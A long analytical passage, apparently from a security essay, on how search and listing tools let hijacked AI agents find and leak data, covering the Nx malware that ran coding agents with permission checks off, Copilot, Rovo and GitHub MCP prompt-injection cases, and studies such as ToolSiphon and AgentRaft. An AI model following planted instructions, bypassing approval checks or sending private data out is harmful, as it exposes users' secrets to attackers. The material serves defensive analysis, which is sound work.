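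Gont and Chown (2016), in *Network Reconnaissance in IPv6 Networks*, explain why the assumption was too optimistic. Administrators like addresses they can remember, so they often fill most of the address with zeros and put a small number at the end. In the measurements they collect, 57% of web servers and 93% of mail servers had addresses of this kind. A subnet has at most about 17 million such addresses, and checking them all at the WhatsApp speed would take eight minutes. Only 6% of web servers and 0.6% of mail servers had addresses that looked random, compared with 70% of ordinary users' devices, whose software picks the addresses.

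In the thousand-document example, the documents had either random identifiers or ordinary file names. An IPv6 network can have both random and predictable addresses, and the size of the address space protects only the machines whose addresses are random.

When names or addresses are harder to guess, any remaining list of them also becomes more valuable. In the internet's naming system, a zone transfer hands over all the records for a domain at once. Gont and Chown think that restricting zone transfers is probably more important under IPv6 than before, when an attacker who was refused the list could scan for addresses instead. This is good evidence for the first premise, that discovery enlarges an intruder's reach. It also suggests that an organisation that switches to random file names should check more carefully who can list them.

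An intruder already inside a network has much less need to guess addresses. If they have a login, they can read the addresses of other machines from logs and settings, including the known_hosts file. Even without a login, they can send one message to a group address on the local network and collect replies from many of the machines there. Gont and Chown still recommend unpredictable addresses, but only as one "(relatively small) layer" of defence.

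### An intruder with an agent

Someone who takes over an AI agent by planting text for it to read is in much the same position as the intruder with a login. The agent uses its user's login, so the check that First American lacked would not stop its requests.

A visitor going through the documents on First American's site in sequence could have opened thousands before finding one worth stealing. An agent that can search by description may need only one query. Random file names do little to protect against this kind of search, because it matches the contents of the documents.

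Rate limits are much less effective against hijacked agents for the same reason. WhatsApp could set a generous limit because its attackers needed billions of lookups. A hijacked agent might make only three searches and open two files, no more than a normal agent would when looking for a supplier contract. A cap on distinct files would still slow down an attacker who wanted the whole drive, and it might limit the damage considerably, but it would not prevent the theft of a single valuable file.

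Hashing transfers to agents even less well. It worked for SSH because the user types the computer's name, so the program only has to confirm a name it has been given. But the user who wanted last quarter's contract did not know the file's name. An agent that fetches orders by exact order number could manage with lookup alone, but it has little need for a listing tool anyway.

Capital One is a useful precedent for agents of that kind. If an agent's job never uses its permission to list, that permission is easy to remove, and if it has to stay, any use of it should trigger an alarm. The alarm would be useless for a general-purpose assistant or a coding agent, because listing folders is part of its normal work.

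The OpenSSH developer's complaint applies to agents too, because agents pick up names from whatever they read. An agent may already have seen most of the names by the time an organisation removes its listing tool.

Older intruders had the advantage of seeing what they found. Whoever listed Capital One's folders, for example, could read the list and decide what to copy. An attacker who plants text in a shared document usually can't see what the agent finds, unless the agent replies to them or sends the results somewhere they can read. They have to write instructions for a drive they have never seen and rely on the agent to choose the right files.

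## Reconnaissance through someone else's agent

Intruders who get into a company's systems still have to find out what it holds and where, a stage called reconnaissance. They can do this without AI. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes a 2025 intrusion in which a criminal group got into an employee's account through the help desk, then searched the company's shared documents in Microsoft SharePoint for descriptions of the network. Microsoft (2026) reports that another group searched victims' stored files for documents about remote access. Neither account mentions an AI agent.

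An agent that is already connected to those files could do the same work, and it has some advantages over a search box.

### What an intruder gains

*Exploiting Copilot AI for SharePoint* (Barradell-Johns, 2025) describes authorised tests by Pen Test Partners, a firm that companies hire to break into their systems. The testers worked from employees' accounts and used the AI agents that Microsoft builds into SharePoint. The agents had the employees' permissions, so the testers needed no further login.

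The agents could also search by meaning. Keyword search is awkward for outsiders because they don't know a company's project names and abbreviations, but the testers could describe what they wanted and the agents could explain the jargon. The testers used the agents to find passwords, the names of internal servers and old security reports that might list unfixed flaws.

Using the agents also left fewer visible traces. When an agent read a file for the testers, the account they were using did not appear in the file's list of viewers, and the file did not appear among the account's recent files. Either trace might have alerted an employee. Administrators can use Microsoft's monitoring tools to see who used an agent and which files it read, but Barradell-Johns found that even mature organisations weren't watching for malicious use. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon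 Tool* (2026) adds that an attacker can replace dozens of file views with a few queries, which alarms designed around file views may miss. Varonis sells data security products and gives no example of a real intruder doing this.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) plays down the tests because an intruder has to take over an account first, and the agent can reach only what that account can. This is the obscurity objection again, and it is right about permissions. But the article concedes that an intruder with Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, can retrieve data "faster than ever before" and leave fewer traces. That speed would be valuable to an intruder who may lose the account at any moment.

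### The Nx attack

The best-documented real attack of this kind took place in August 2025. Nx, a free set of tools for building software, is installed about six million times a week. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, attackers stole Nx's publishing credentials and released malicious versions of several packages, which stayed available for four hours.

Installing one of these versions ran a script that collected credentials from the developer's computer, including GitHub access tokens. The script also checked for the AI coding agents Claude (from Anthropic), Gemini (from Google) and Q (from Amazon). If it found one, it started the agent with the usual permission checks switched off and asked it to list files likely to hold secrets. The script then uploaded what it gathered to a public page under the victim's GitHub account.

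The agents were there only for discovery. They had to write down where the files were, and the script did the copying.

GitGuardian (2025), a company that scans GitHub for leaked credentials, found 2,349 distinct credentials from 1,079 compromised systems. The malware targeted an agent on 366 systems, and the agent produced the inventory on 95 of them (26%).

### Why most of the agents failed

GitGuardian suspects that many of the agents refused, and some said they would not run what looked like credential theft. But *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, suggests that refusals were only part of the explanation. Claude refused in almost a quarter of its runs, and Gemini refused less often. Almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because, by default, it could work only inside the current project's folder. Other agents had no working login or had run out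 of credit.

Many completed inventories were useless because the agent searched only Nx's own folder and listed the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

In *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack* (2025), McCarty, head of research at the security firm Safety, reran the attack on a test computer. McCarty found that the attackers had released at least four versions of their request in about two hours. Claude's success rates on the four were 0%, 100%, 20% and 50%, and Gemini's were 100%, 50%, 0% and 50%. These rough figures come from a small number of runs on one Mac and may not carry over to victims' machines. Wiz linked the second version's wording to refusals in the real attack, although Claude carried out that version every time in McCarty's test.

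Some of the successful runs also returned far too many entries. One of Claude's inventories had 181,071, so the attackers would still have had to do most of the searching.

### What the agents added

Wiz examined more than 20,000 files that the agents had picked out and found fewer than 100 working credentials, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms. The whole attack leaked more than 2,000 verified credentials, so the agents contributed less than 5% of them.

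The worst damage came from GitHub tokens, which the script could take without an agent. Two days after the release, the attackers used stolen tokens to make victims' private code public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 exposed repositories containing 82,901 secrets, while Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes one case in which the malware infected an employee's computer and stole a GitHub token. Starting with that token, an intruder gained full control of the company's cloud account less than 72 hours after the infection. Google Cloud says only that the malware used the agent on that computer to "attempt" an inventory.

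Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, attributes a larger role to the agent, and describes a case in which the same malware used an agent to help locate and steal GitHub tokens. That may be true of the case it investigated, but Wiz's figures suggest the case was not typical. Mandiant also says that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 still came from ordinary human and organisational failures.

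The agents were also largely redundant. The script already ran with the user's permissions, so using an agent gave it no extra access. In McCarty's tests, Gemini ran a standard file-search program, which the script could have run itself. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), based on an interview with McCarty, presents the agent as a discovery tool that could adapt to each computer. Wiz thinks the novelty of using an agent might have helped the malware get past security software. Both advantages are plausible, but neither firm shows that either made a difference in this attack.

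Nx is therefore weak evidence that agents make intruders more dangerous. It is also a poor test of the first premise, that discovery enlarges what an intruder can reach, because this intruder could already list files without an agent. An attacker who can only plant text for an agent to read can't run a script on the victim's computer, so the agent may be the only way to explore it. The Nx figures don't measure how much an agent would find for that attacker.

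The failure rates also date from August 2025. Agents have become much more capable since then, so they should fail at fewer searches, though they may refuse just as often. Attackers are still trying the idea. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, reports live malware on a customer's computer that tried to use the user's coding agent against them.

Google Cloud recommends that companies monitor agents as closely as administrators' command-line tools and look for unusual discovery activity, such as long inventories of sensitive files. For a coding agent, this is more practical than triggering an alert on every folder listing.

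### A collection, one answer at a time

Many companies offer the public an agent that answers questions from a private collection, such as medical guidelines or research reports. Each visitor is supposed to get an answer to their own question, but a persistent visitor may be able to reassemble much of the collection without breaking in.

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an automated attack called ToolSiphon. The attacker cannot call the search tool directly and sees only the agent's final answers. The researchers gave each test agent ten tools, one of which searched the collection they wanted to copy. They used six collections of 200 records each, including medical consultations, marketing emails and laws, and allowed 200 questions per attack.

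ToolSiphon recovered 74.3% of the records on average when the attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, and 66.3% without them. The best of the earlier methods adapted for comparison recovered 47.0% with the descriptions and 42.2% without them. The main tests used Gemini 3 Flash, and the attack also worked against agents running GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Limiting a visitor to one answer at a time slows them down but does not cap how many records they can collect. If each question returns five random records from a collection of 200, the chance that 200 questions all miss a particular record is (1 − 5/200)^200, or about 0.6%, so the visitor should end up with about 99% of the collection.

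Real questions are not random. People ask about the same common problems, and the search keeps returning the same records. ToolSiphon avoids much of this repetition by using details from earlier answers to steer later questions towards material it has not yet seen. Zang and colleagues compared it with three sets of ordinary questions on the medical collection:

| Questions | Records recovered after 200 | After 500 | After 1,000 |
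|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions written by a model | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| Public health questions | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| Expert medical questions | 41% | 45% | 53% |
| ToolSiphon | 82% | – | – |

A lifetime cap like WhatsApp's is harder to apply here, because the number of questions a heavy user asks is much closer to the number an attacker needs. With 200 questions each, ToolSiphon recovered 164 of the 200 medical records and the expert questions recovered 82. A limit could still help, since few patients will ask a medical assistant 200 questions, though hospital staff might.

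The defences that Zang and colleagues tried reduced the losses but did not stop them. A filter for suspicious words lowered recovery of the medical records only from 82% to 77%, because ToolSiphon's questions look like ordinary requests. Having another model judge each question's intent worked better. The strongest general defence was instructing the agent to refuse attempts to extract data, which reduced recovery to 58% for the medical records, from 59% to 42% for the emails and from 74% to 63% for the laws. Most of these defences judge one question or answer at a time, but the attack becomes apparent only over many of them.

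The researchers also built private agents on three commercial platforms, OpenAI's GPTs, Coze and Dify, and gave them a similar instruction. The attack still worked on all three, though less well on GPTs for some collections. All of these results come from tests on the researchers' own agents.

Larger collections offered some protection. With the number of questions fixed at 200, recovery held steady up to 500 records, then gradually fell as the collection grew to 1,000. A company with a million documents has less reason to worry about losing the whole collection, though it could still lose the part a competitor wants.

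The ToolSiphon attack can recover only the records that an agent is permitted to show a visitor. But 56.2% of the 4,626 tools that Zang and colleagues surveyed had no permissions of their own, so anyone who can use an agent with such a tool may be able to read the whole collection by asking enough questions.

The study shows that an attacker can extract most of a small collection through an agent's search tool. It does not show how much of the loss is due to search, because it did not test an agent that could only fetch records by name. If the names were random identifiers, the attacker would presumably have got almost nothing from such an agent, but it would also have been of little use to patients.

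### What a list of tools is worth

ToolSiphon also gives a rough measure of what an attacker gains from knowing an agent's tools. When an agent has several similar tools, a question meant for one may go to another. Descriptions of the other tools help the attacker write questions that only the intended tool would answer. In the main tests, these descriptions raised recovery from 66.3% to 74.3%. Without them, ToolSiphon made up plausible descriptions and did nearly as well.

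In both cases the attacker knew roughly what the target tool did, and that knowledge seems to have helped the attacker more. In tests without descriptions of the other tools, average recovery across three collections fell from 65.3% to as low as 52.3% when Zang and colleagues degraded the target's description. But a company can hardly keep this information secret, because it has to tell customers what its agent is for.

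The Nx attackers' script had ready-made settings for three widely sold agents, whose abilities anyone can read about or try out, so the attackers didn't need a private tool list. They couldn't know in advance which victims had one of these agents, but the script could check each computer it reached. About a third of victims had one by GitGuardian's count, and half by Wiz's.

A tool list is more useful to someone attacking a particular company, because public documentation does not reveal what that company has connected to its agent, as the contrast between the MITRE and OpenClaw ratings showed. Hiding the names of standard tools achieves little, but a company has good reason to stop its agent from telling strangers what else it has connected.

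## Search in data theft, from gathering to exit

An attacker who hijacks an agent with planted text still needs the agent to find data worth stealing and send it where the attacker can read it. Reports of such attacks often blame the agent's "search", but that word covers both tools for finding the data and tools for sending it out.

Internal search gathers data by going through the user's mail, chats and files and adding the matches to the prompt. At that point nothing has reached the attacker, but web tools can send the data out. When an agent opens a web page, the site's owner can see the address it requested, which has room for a line or two of stolen text. A web search is less useful to a thief, because the query normally reaches only the company that runs the search engine.

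A control that sorts tools by whether they change anything can miss data being sent out as well as data being found, because it will class both web tools as read-only.

### Three disclosures from 2026

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which answers questions from a company's mail, calendar and files. The victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The attack combined three weaknesses. Copilot treated text from the link as an instruction, a filter cleaned up Copilot's answer slightly too late, and a Microsoft service that the browser trusted forwarded a request to an outside server.

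In the demonstration, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and leaked the title of an email. Even a title can contain a login code, and The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that such codes, like password-reset links, often stay valid for several minutes. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although it scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale, partly because the victim had to click a link.

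*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot found by the security company Cato Networks. Each began with an email, and the victim did not have to open it or click anything. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed the instructions hidden in it. Internal search therefore retrieved both the attacker's instructions and the data to be stolen.

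The three attacks got the data out in different ways. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), one used image loading, another used documents that Copilot generated, and the third used Copilot's ability to run code, which was supposed to have no network access.

The third disclosure, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, demonstrates an attack on Rovo, Atlassian's agent. A user uploads a file with hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some tickets in Jira, Atlassian's task tracker. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, Atlassian's tool for shared documents, then sends tickets and documents to the attacker by opening a web address. It does not ask for approval, and a user who reopens the chat later sees only the suggested ticket updates.

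| Case | What search could reach | Kind of exit | Known real attacks | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak (June 2026) | Mail, calendar, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive | Image loading through a trusted Microsoft service | None, according to Microsoft | Microsoft fixed it on its own servers |
| ReLeak (December 2026) | Mail, chats and files | Image loading, generated documents, running code | None known to Cato | Microsoft fixed the three exits between 17 September and 15 November |
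| Rovo (2026) | Jira, Confluence and connected services | Opening a web address | PromptArmor describes a demonstration | None when PromptArmor published, more than two months after telling Atlassian |

In all three cases, search could reach any data the user could. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) describes Copilot as effectively a new interface to all of an organisation's data.

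The ways the data leaves have less in common, and some involve no tool call. In SearchLeak, the data left when the victim's browser displayed Copilot's answer. Removing every web tool from the agent would not have stopped the leak.

These are demonstrations by companies that sell security products, so they establish that the attacks worked but not that anyone lost data.

### A web tool as the exit

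*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models would complete such a theft. The researchers built an agent with one tool for querying an internal knowledge base, which contained a secret about a fictional project, and another for fetching web pages. A user asked the agent to summarise a blog post in which the researchers had hidden instructions. The attack succeeded if the agent retrieved the secret and sent it to the researchers' server using the same web tool that had fetched the blog post.

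The researchers tested 28 models on 89 attack texts in 12 versions each, which made 1,068 attempts per model. One version of each text was the original, and the others rephrased, translated or disguised it.

Attack success rates ranged from 72.4% for xAI's Grok 4 to zero for six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano. The rate was 1.4% or lower for half of the models and above 10% for only five. Grok 4 accounted for about a third of all successful attacks, so an average across the models would be a poor estimate of any one model's rate.

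A model's size did not predict how often it leaked the secret. The larger of two Qwen3 models leaked it in 28.3% of attempts and the smaller in 8.2%, but the larger of two Hermes 4 models leaked it in 0.1% and the smaller in 6.0%. The company that made the model was a better predictor, as no model from OpenAI, Google or Amazon exceeded 1.4%. But xAI's three models ranged from 4.5% to 72.4%, so a customer could not safely judge a model by its maker's other products.

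Rall and colleagues credit OpenAI's results to training that teaches models to rank instructions by source, with text returned by tools near the bottom. That is plausible, but the experiment compared finished models and could not isolate the effect of training.

Disguising the attack text generally made it less effective. The original versions worked in just over 12% of attempts, more often than any altered version. Each text got only one try per model, so a persistent attacker should do better. But the agent had no defences beyond the model's own, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

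The experiment provides much more evidence about the exit than about discovery. The hidden instructions named the project whose secret the agent was to steal, so the query was close to a lookup and the agent did not have to find out what the company held. An attacker who knew nothing about the company would have needed a broader search, and the success rates do not show how well that would have worked. The researchers also sent the agent straight to the malicious page, whereas a real attacker would have had to get the page into the agent's search results.

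### Sending too much without an attacker

Agents also send out private data when nobody has attacked them. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to take the date and amount of a payment from a transaction record and email them to an auditor. The tool that reads the record returns all of it, including the card number and security code, and the agent puts those in the email too.

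Lin and colleagues define the over-exposed data as

D_OE = (D_trans \ (D_nec ∪ D_int)) ∩ D_total

Here D_total is everything the reading tool returned, D_trans is what the agent sent, D_int is what the user meant to share, and D_nec is anything else the task needed. The formula gives the data that the reading tool returned and the agent sent, except what the user meant to share or the task needed. In the example, this leaves the card number and security code.

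Because D_OE is always part of D_total, an agent cannot over-expose a field that its tools never returned. If the reading tool had returned only the date and the amount, the agent could not have leaked the card number in the email. Likewise, Google's search tool for Drive, which returns long extracts, gives an agent far more to leak than a search tool that returns only titles.

AgentRaft is a system that tests for this problem. It maps the routes data can take from a tool that retrieves it to a tool that sends it to someone else, then writes realistic requests that should make an agent follow each route. Three language models vote on whether each extra field was necessary.

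Lin and colleagues ran it on five existing agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and Hermes. All five used the same simulated tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agents followed the intended route in 2,337 tests and over-exposed data in 759 of them (32.48%). In the affected tests, 79.57% of the fields they sent were neither intended nor necessary.

The 32% figure counts a test as a failure if any of its runs over-exposed data, and each test had up to five runs with different requests. Counting runs separately gives 26%. The voting models also make mistakes. In an earlier trial on four purpose-built agents, human reviewers confirmed 295 of the 319 routes that AgentRaft reported. If the same share of the 759 is real, the 32% falls to about 30%. Every request was designed to make an agent retrieve data and send it on, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary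 tasks leak data.

The comparison between agents is more informative, because they all used the same model. Claude Code over-exposed data in 12% of runs, Hermes in 23%, and the other three in 31% to 34%. The surrounding software evidently matters a great deal. Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents differ in how much retrieved material they keep, summarise or pass on to the next tool. (The ranking may not hold for the products as sold, which normally run on other models.)

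The kind of work mattered even more. Agents over-exposed data in 42% of runs that involved social platforms, but in only 5% of runs that involved data management and analysis.

### Skills that are safe alone

AgentRaft tests routes that exist because one agent has both a tool that retrieves data and a tool that sends it. Users can create more of these routes by installing skills, add-ons that bundle instructions with optional code. An agent with one skill that reads files and another that contacts web services can do both in the same session.

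In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for such combinations among 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a registry for OpenClaw. They used a scanner that searches each skill's code and description for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. They considered ten combinations of abilities dangerous. The scanner found none of these combinations in 651 of the skills. Those skills make 211,575 possible pairs, and in 47,075 of them (22%) the two skills together had at least one dangerous combination.

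The most common combination was reading files and sending data over a network, which appeared in 33,708 pairs of skills. Together, the two skills in each pair seem to provide the abilities needed to steal data, but each would have passed a check on its own. The figure does not show that anyone installed both skills, that either contains a flaw, or that an agent would use them together to leak a file.

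Many of the pairs may not have both abilities. The scanner reacts to descriptions as well as code, so a skill can trigger it just by mentioning a web service. Wang and colleagues had a language model independently label a sample of 50 skills, and its labels for file reading matched the scanner's barely more often than chance.

They therefore had a person examine 20 of the flagged pairs for each dangerous combination. For file reading with network access, the reviewer judged 2 of the 20 to be a real risk. If that 10% rate applied to all 33,708 pairs, it would mean about 3,400 risky pairs, but the sample is small, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 32%, or from about 400 pairs to more than 10,000. The reviewer also saw the verdicts of two language models before deciding, which could have influenced the result.

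Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would act on dangerous combinations. In 27 trials with planted instructions, none of the three Claude models attempted the forbidden action. They attempted it more often when the user asked for it. In another experiment, six models from other companies received a fixed request to download and run a program. They complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, and in 11 of 18 with a pair that the scanner had flagged as dangerous for that purpose, which suggests that the request mattered more than the skills. That pair was not the combination of file reading and network access, so the result is only indirect evidence about data theft.

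The study also provides little information about discovery itself, because its file-reading label covers both skills that can list a folder and skills that can open only a file the user names.

### The case for closing exits first

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the three conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. An attacker needs all three, so removing any one prevents the theft.

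Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers harm done without sending anything out, such as deleting files.

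Both schemes let the designer choose which condition to remove, and there is a good argument for removing the exit first. People buy workplace assistants for their access to private data, and untrusted content is hard to keep out because anyone can send an email. Many exits, by contrast, contribute little to the product. Copilot can answer a question about a contract without loading an image from a stranger's server. On this view, engineers should leave search as it is and prevent the data it finds from leaving the system.

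SearchLeak fits this argument well. Varonis says the attack needed all three weaknesses, so closing the exit would have been enough to stop it. Narrower search would have been less effective. The Next Web suggests that companies let Copilot index less content, which would have protected old files that nobody needed. But the most urgent target was a login code that had just arrived by email, and an assistant would be of little use if it couldn't search recent email.

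In the experiment by Rall and colleagues, either measure would have worked. The agent needed its web tool to read the blog post, but the researchers could have blocked the tool from opening any address that the user had not supplied. They could also have disconnected the knowledge base, because summarising a public blog post requires no internal data. The attacker would then have had no internal data to steal.

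Rovo shows how hard it can be to know that an exit is closed. Atlassian lets an organisation switch off web search for all its users, but the attack worked even then. According to PromptArmor, the setting removed the search tool but left the tool that opens the results, which was the one that carried data out. Blocking that tool as well might not have been enough, since PromptArmor found that Rovo also loads images in its answers, another well-known way to leak data.

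Narrower search would have reduced the data theft through Rovo but not prevented it. The user had asked for help with Jira tickets, and the attacker got Confluence documents as well as tickets. If Rovo had searched only Jira for that request, the attacker would have got only the tickets. How much less useful this limit would make Rovo depends on how often it needs a document to make sense of a ticket.

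ReLeak is the hardest case for the exit-first view. Closing all three of its exits would have been enough, but fixing one left the other two open. Faisal reports that Cato had told Microsoft about all three by 20 August. Microsoft fixed the last one on 15 November, 87 days later. That exit loaded images through a trusted Microsoft service, the same general route as SearchLeak, which Microsoft had already fixed by mid-June. Narrower search would have limited what an attacker could take through any of the three, even before Microsoft fixed them.

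Researchers have found other ways to get data out of Copilot. The ReLeak team disclosed a similar attack, EchoLeak, in June 2025. Varonis found one called Reprompt in the consumer version, and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another, CoSnitch, that August. Faisal points out that as Copilot gained the ability to display images, write files and run code, each ability became a new way for data to leave.

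A simple model shows why the number of exits matters. The expected loss from an attack is roughly p × e × v, where p is the chance that the planted text takes hold, e is the chance that at least one exit is open, and v is the value of what the agent can gather. If a product has n possible exits, and each independently has a chance q of an undiscovered flaw, then

e = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each exit has a 5% chance of a flaw, an attacker has a 14% chance of finding at least one open among three exits, and a 40% chance among ten. These figures are invented and assume that flaws are independent, while flaws in the same product probably have common causes, but adding features clearly makes it harder to keep e near zero. Reducing v helps no matter which exit is open, because the expected loss halves if search reaches half as much valuable material.

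That last step assumes that an attacker takes whatever is available. An attacker who wants only a login code is unaffected if search stops covering old files, so narrowing search does much less against SearchLeak than against Rovo. Closing the exits, when it works, protects both the login code and the old files. It is therefore the better first priority, particularly for exits that users would hardly miss.

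Restricting where an agent can send data does not help when sending data is the task. The user in the AgentRaft example wanted the agent to email the auditor, so blocking email would have defeated the purpose, and a list of approved recipients would have included the auditor. Asking the user to approve the message might have worked if they read it closely enough to notice a card number. A tool that returned only the date and the amount would not have given the agent the card number, so the user would not have had to catch it.

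The trifecta and the Rule of Two also treat access to private data as something an agent either has or lacks. The two hypothetical agents with the same 1,000 documents would get the same result under both schemes, although only one can list them. A designer can use either scheme to determine that an agent needs a closed exit or a human supervisor, but narrowing the agent's search doesn't change the result, even where that would have kept Rovo's documents out of the attacker's logs.

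## Instructions hidden in what the agent finds

Search can also bring an attacker's instructions to the agent. Every result adds text to the prompt, much of it written by people the user has never met. In the ReLeak attacks, which Cato Networks disclosed in December 2026, Copilot retrieved the attacker's email while answering an ordinary work question, so the victim did not have to open it.

### One document or a shared store

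When a user gives an agent one report to summarise, an attacker has to know which report the user will choose and be able to add text to it.

Many larger data stores accept text from anyone. A stranger can email a company, complain to its help desk or report a bug in its public software. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a complaint about a late delivery, and an agent may read them when a user later asks it to find everything about late deliveries.

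A listing that returns only names leaves less room for instructions than a search that returns long extracts, but even a name can contain one. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes a flaw in GitHub's coding assistant, which added a file's name to the user's prompt. Tenable used an instruction as a file name, and the assistant followed it, though not on every attempt.

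Some agents also search their own notes from earlier sessions. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) points out that text planted in these notes can keep reappearing in later tasks, long after the original source is gone.

### What search adds to reading

Any tool that reads text has this problem, because the model fails to separate instructions from data. The CV in David C's example carries the same hidden line whether the recruiter uploads it or the agent finds it. If a model could reliably tell instructions from data, search would be safe in this respect.

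But with a search tool, an attacker no longer has to predict which document a user will open. Suppose a store holds 10,000 documents, one of them added by the attacker. A user who picks a document at random has a one in 10,000 chance of picking the attacker's, and real users are even less likely to pick it because they tend to choose documents they recognise. A search tool picks documents by how well they match a request, so the attacker only has to write about something that people will ask about.

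If the planted document turns up in 5% of searches on a busy topic, and the staff's agents run 50 such searches in a week, the chance that at least one agent reads it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. These figures are invented. Many good documents on the same topic would push the planted one down the results, but most of the 10,000 documents are about something else and offer no protection.

Listing can make an attack even easier. If a user asks an agent to go through everything in a folder, a planted file doesn't have to match any request.

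It is hard to say how much search adds to the risk in practice, because experiments often skip the search step. Rall and colleagues, for example, sent their agent straight to the malicious page.

### Instruction chaining

Once planted text reaches the model, it can direct the agent to search for something else. The results may contain a name or location that the agent needs for its next step. This technique, called instruction chaining, lets an attacker steer an agent through a system they have never seen.

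To steal data through planted text, an attacker needs the text to reach the model and the agent to learn what data is available, read it and send it out. Listing and search tools can help with the first two steps by returning the planted text and locating the data. An attacker can sometimes do without them, because a user or an automatic process may pass the planted text to the agent, and the attacker may already know the target's name. Reading and sending the data don't require these tools.

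### The GitHub demonstration of May 2025

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), from the Swiss security company Invariant Labs, describes an attack that relied on listing and search both to deliver the planted text and to find the target. On GitHub, a repository holds a project's files, and anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers set up a user with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They then posted an issue containing planted text on the public repository.

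The user asked Claude Opus 4, connected through GitHub's official MCP server, to look at the open issues. The agent went through the list until it reached the planted issue. It then read material from the private repositories and put it into a pull request, a proposed change to the public project that anyone could read. The pull request revealed the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and details of the private repositories, including the name of one.

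Willison's post *GitHub MCP Exploited* quotes part of the planted text, which referred to all of the author's repositories without naming a private one. The agent therefore had to find out which repositories existed before it could read them.

Shen and colleagues describe the case as a real attack, but Invariant Labs used demonstration repositories and reported no victims. Invariant Labs also stressed that the server's code had no flaw, so GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server alone.

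### Responses to the disclosure

In the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, a commenter pointed out that GitHub offers access tokens limited to a single repository. A token limited to the game's repository would have stopped the theft, because the agent could not have read the private repositories even if it had known their names. This is the obscurity objection again, and it is hard to answer here because the user had asked about only one repository and had named it.

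Invariant Labs also recommends limiting access, but considers fixed tokens too rigid. It proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session, and sells a product that can enforce this rule. The user could then work on a different repository in a new session without creating a new token. The rule would still prevent some legitimate work, such as copying a fix from a private project to its public version.

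As another safeguard, the Claude application asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers say that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that confirmation helps only if the user checks the details of every action, which becomes a burden with heavy use.

GitHub later added several protections. In August 2025, it began scanning its server's tool calls on public repositories for credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, and blocking calls that contained any. GitHub warned that this would not stop leaks of other data. The demonstration's pull request contained a salary and a moving plan, which are not credentials, so the scan would probably not have blocked it.

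In December 2025, GitHub started removing invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. GitHub's example of hidden text is a request for a list of the user's private repositories, so its engineers evidently expect attackers to begin with discovery. The filter makes it harder to hide instructions from human readers, but it doesn't remove instructions written in visible text.

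GitHub introduced an optional lockdown mode at the same time. In public repositories, it shows the agent only text from people with push access, meaning permission to change the code, but it doesn't limit how widely the agent can search. Lockdown mode would have stopped the demonstration, which assumed an attacker without push access.

Lockdown also keeps the agent from seeing outsiders' contributions, which are much of the reason for having a public issue list. When someone proposed a filter of this kind shortly after the disclosure, DevClass called it "interesting but crude". Agents that sort incoming issues or detect spam need to read strangers' text, and GitHub says users may turn lockdown off for them if other safety controls are in place.

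Lockdown can also block more than users expect. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test by someone who was not a collaborator on the repository. With lockdown on, the tester could read neither of two issues, although one issue's author probably had push access. The tester's token apparently lacked permission to check the authors' status. The mode therefore suits a project's maintainers better than people who only follow it.

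### A chain without discovery

Levi's *GitLost* described another demonstration against GitHub in July 2026, this time targeting Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs an agent automatically after certain events. The agent started when someone assigned an issue, and it could read other repositories in the same organisation. Levi's team at the security company Noma posted an issue that looked like a note from a sales executive. The agent replied with a public comment containing the contents of a file from a private repository.

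According to mcp.directory's *GitLost*, the planted issue named the private repository. The agent did not have to search for it, or for the issue.

| Part of the chain | Invariant Labs, May 2025 | GitLost, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
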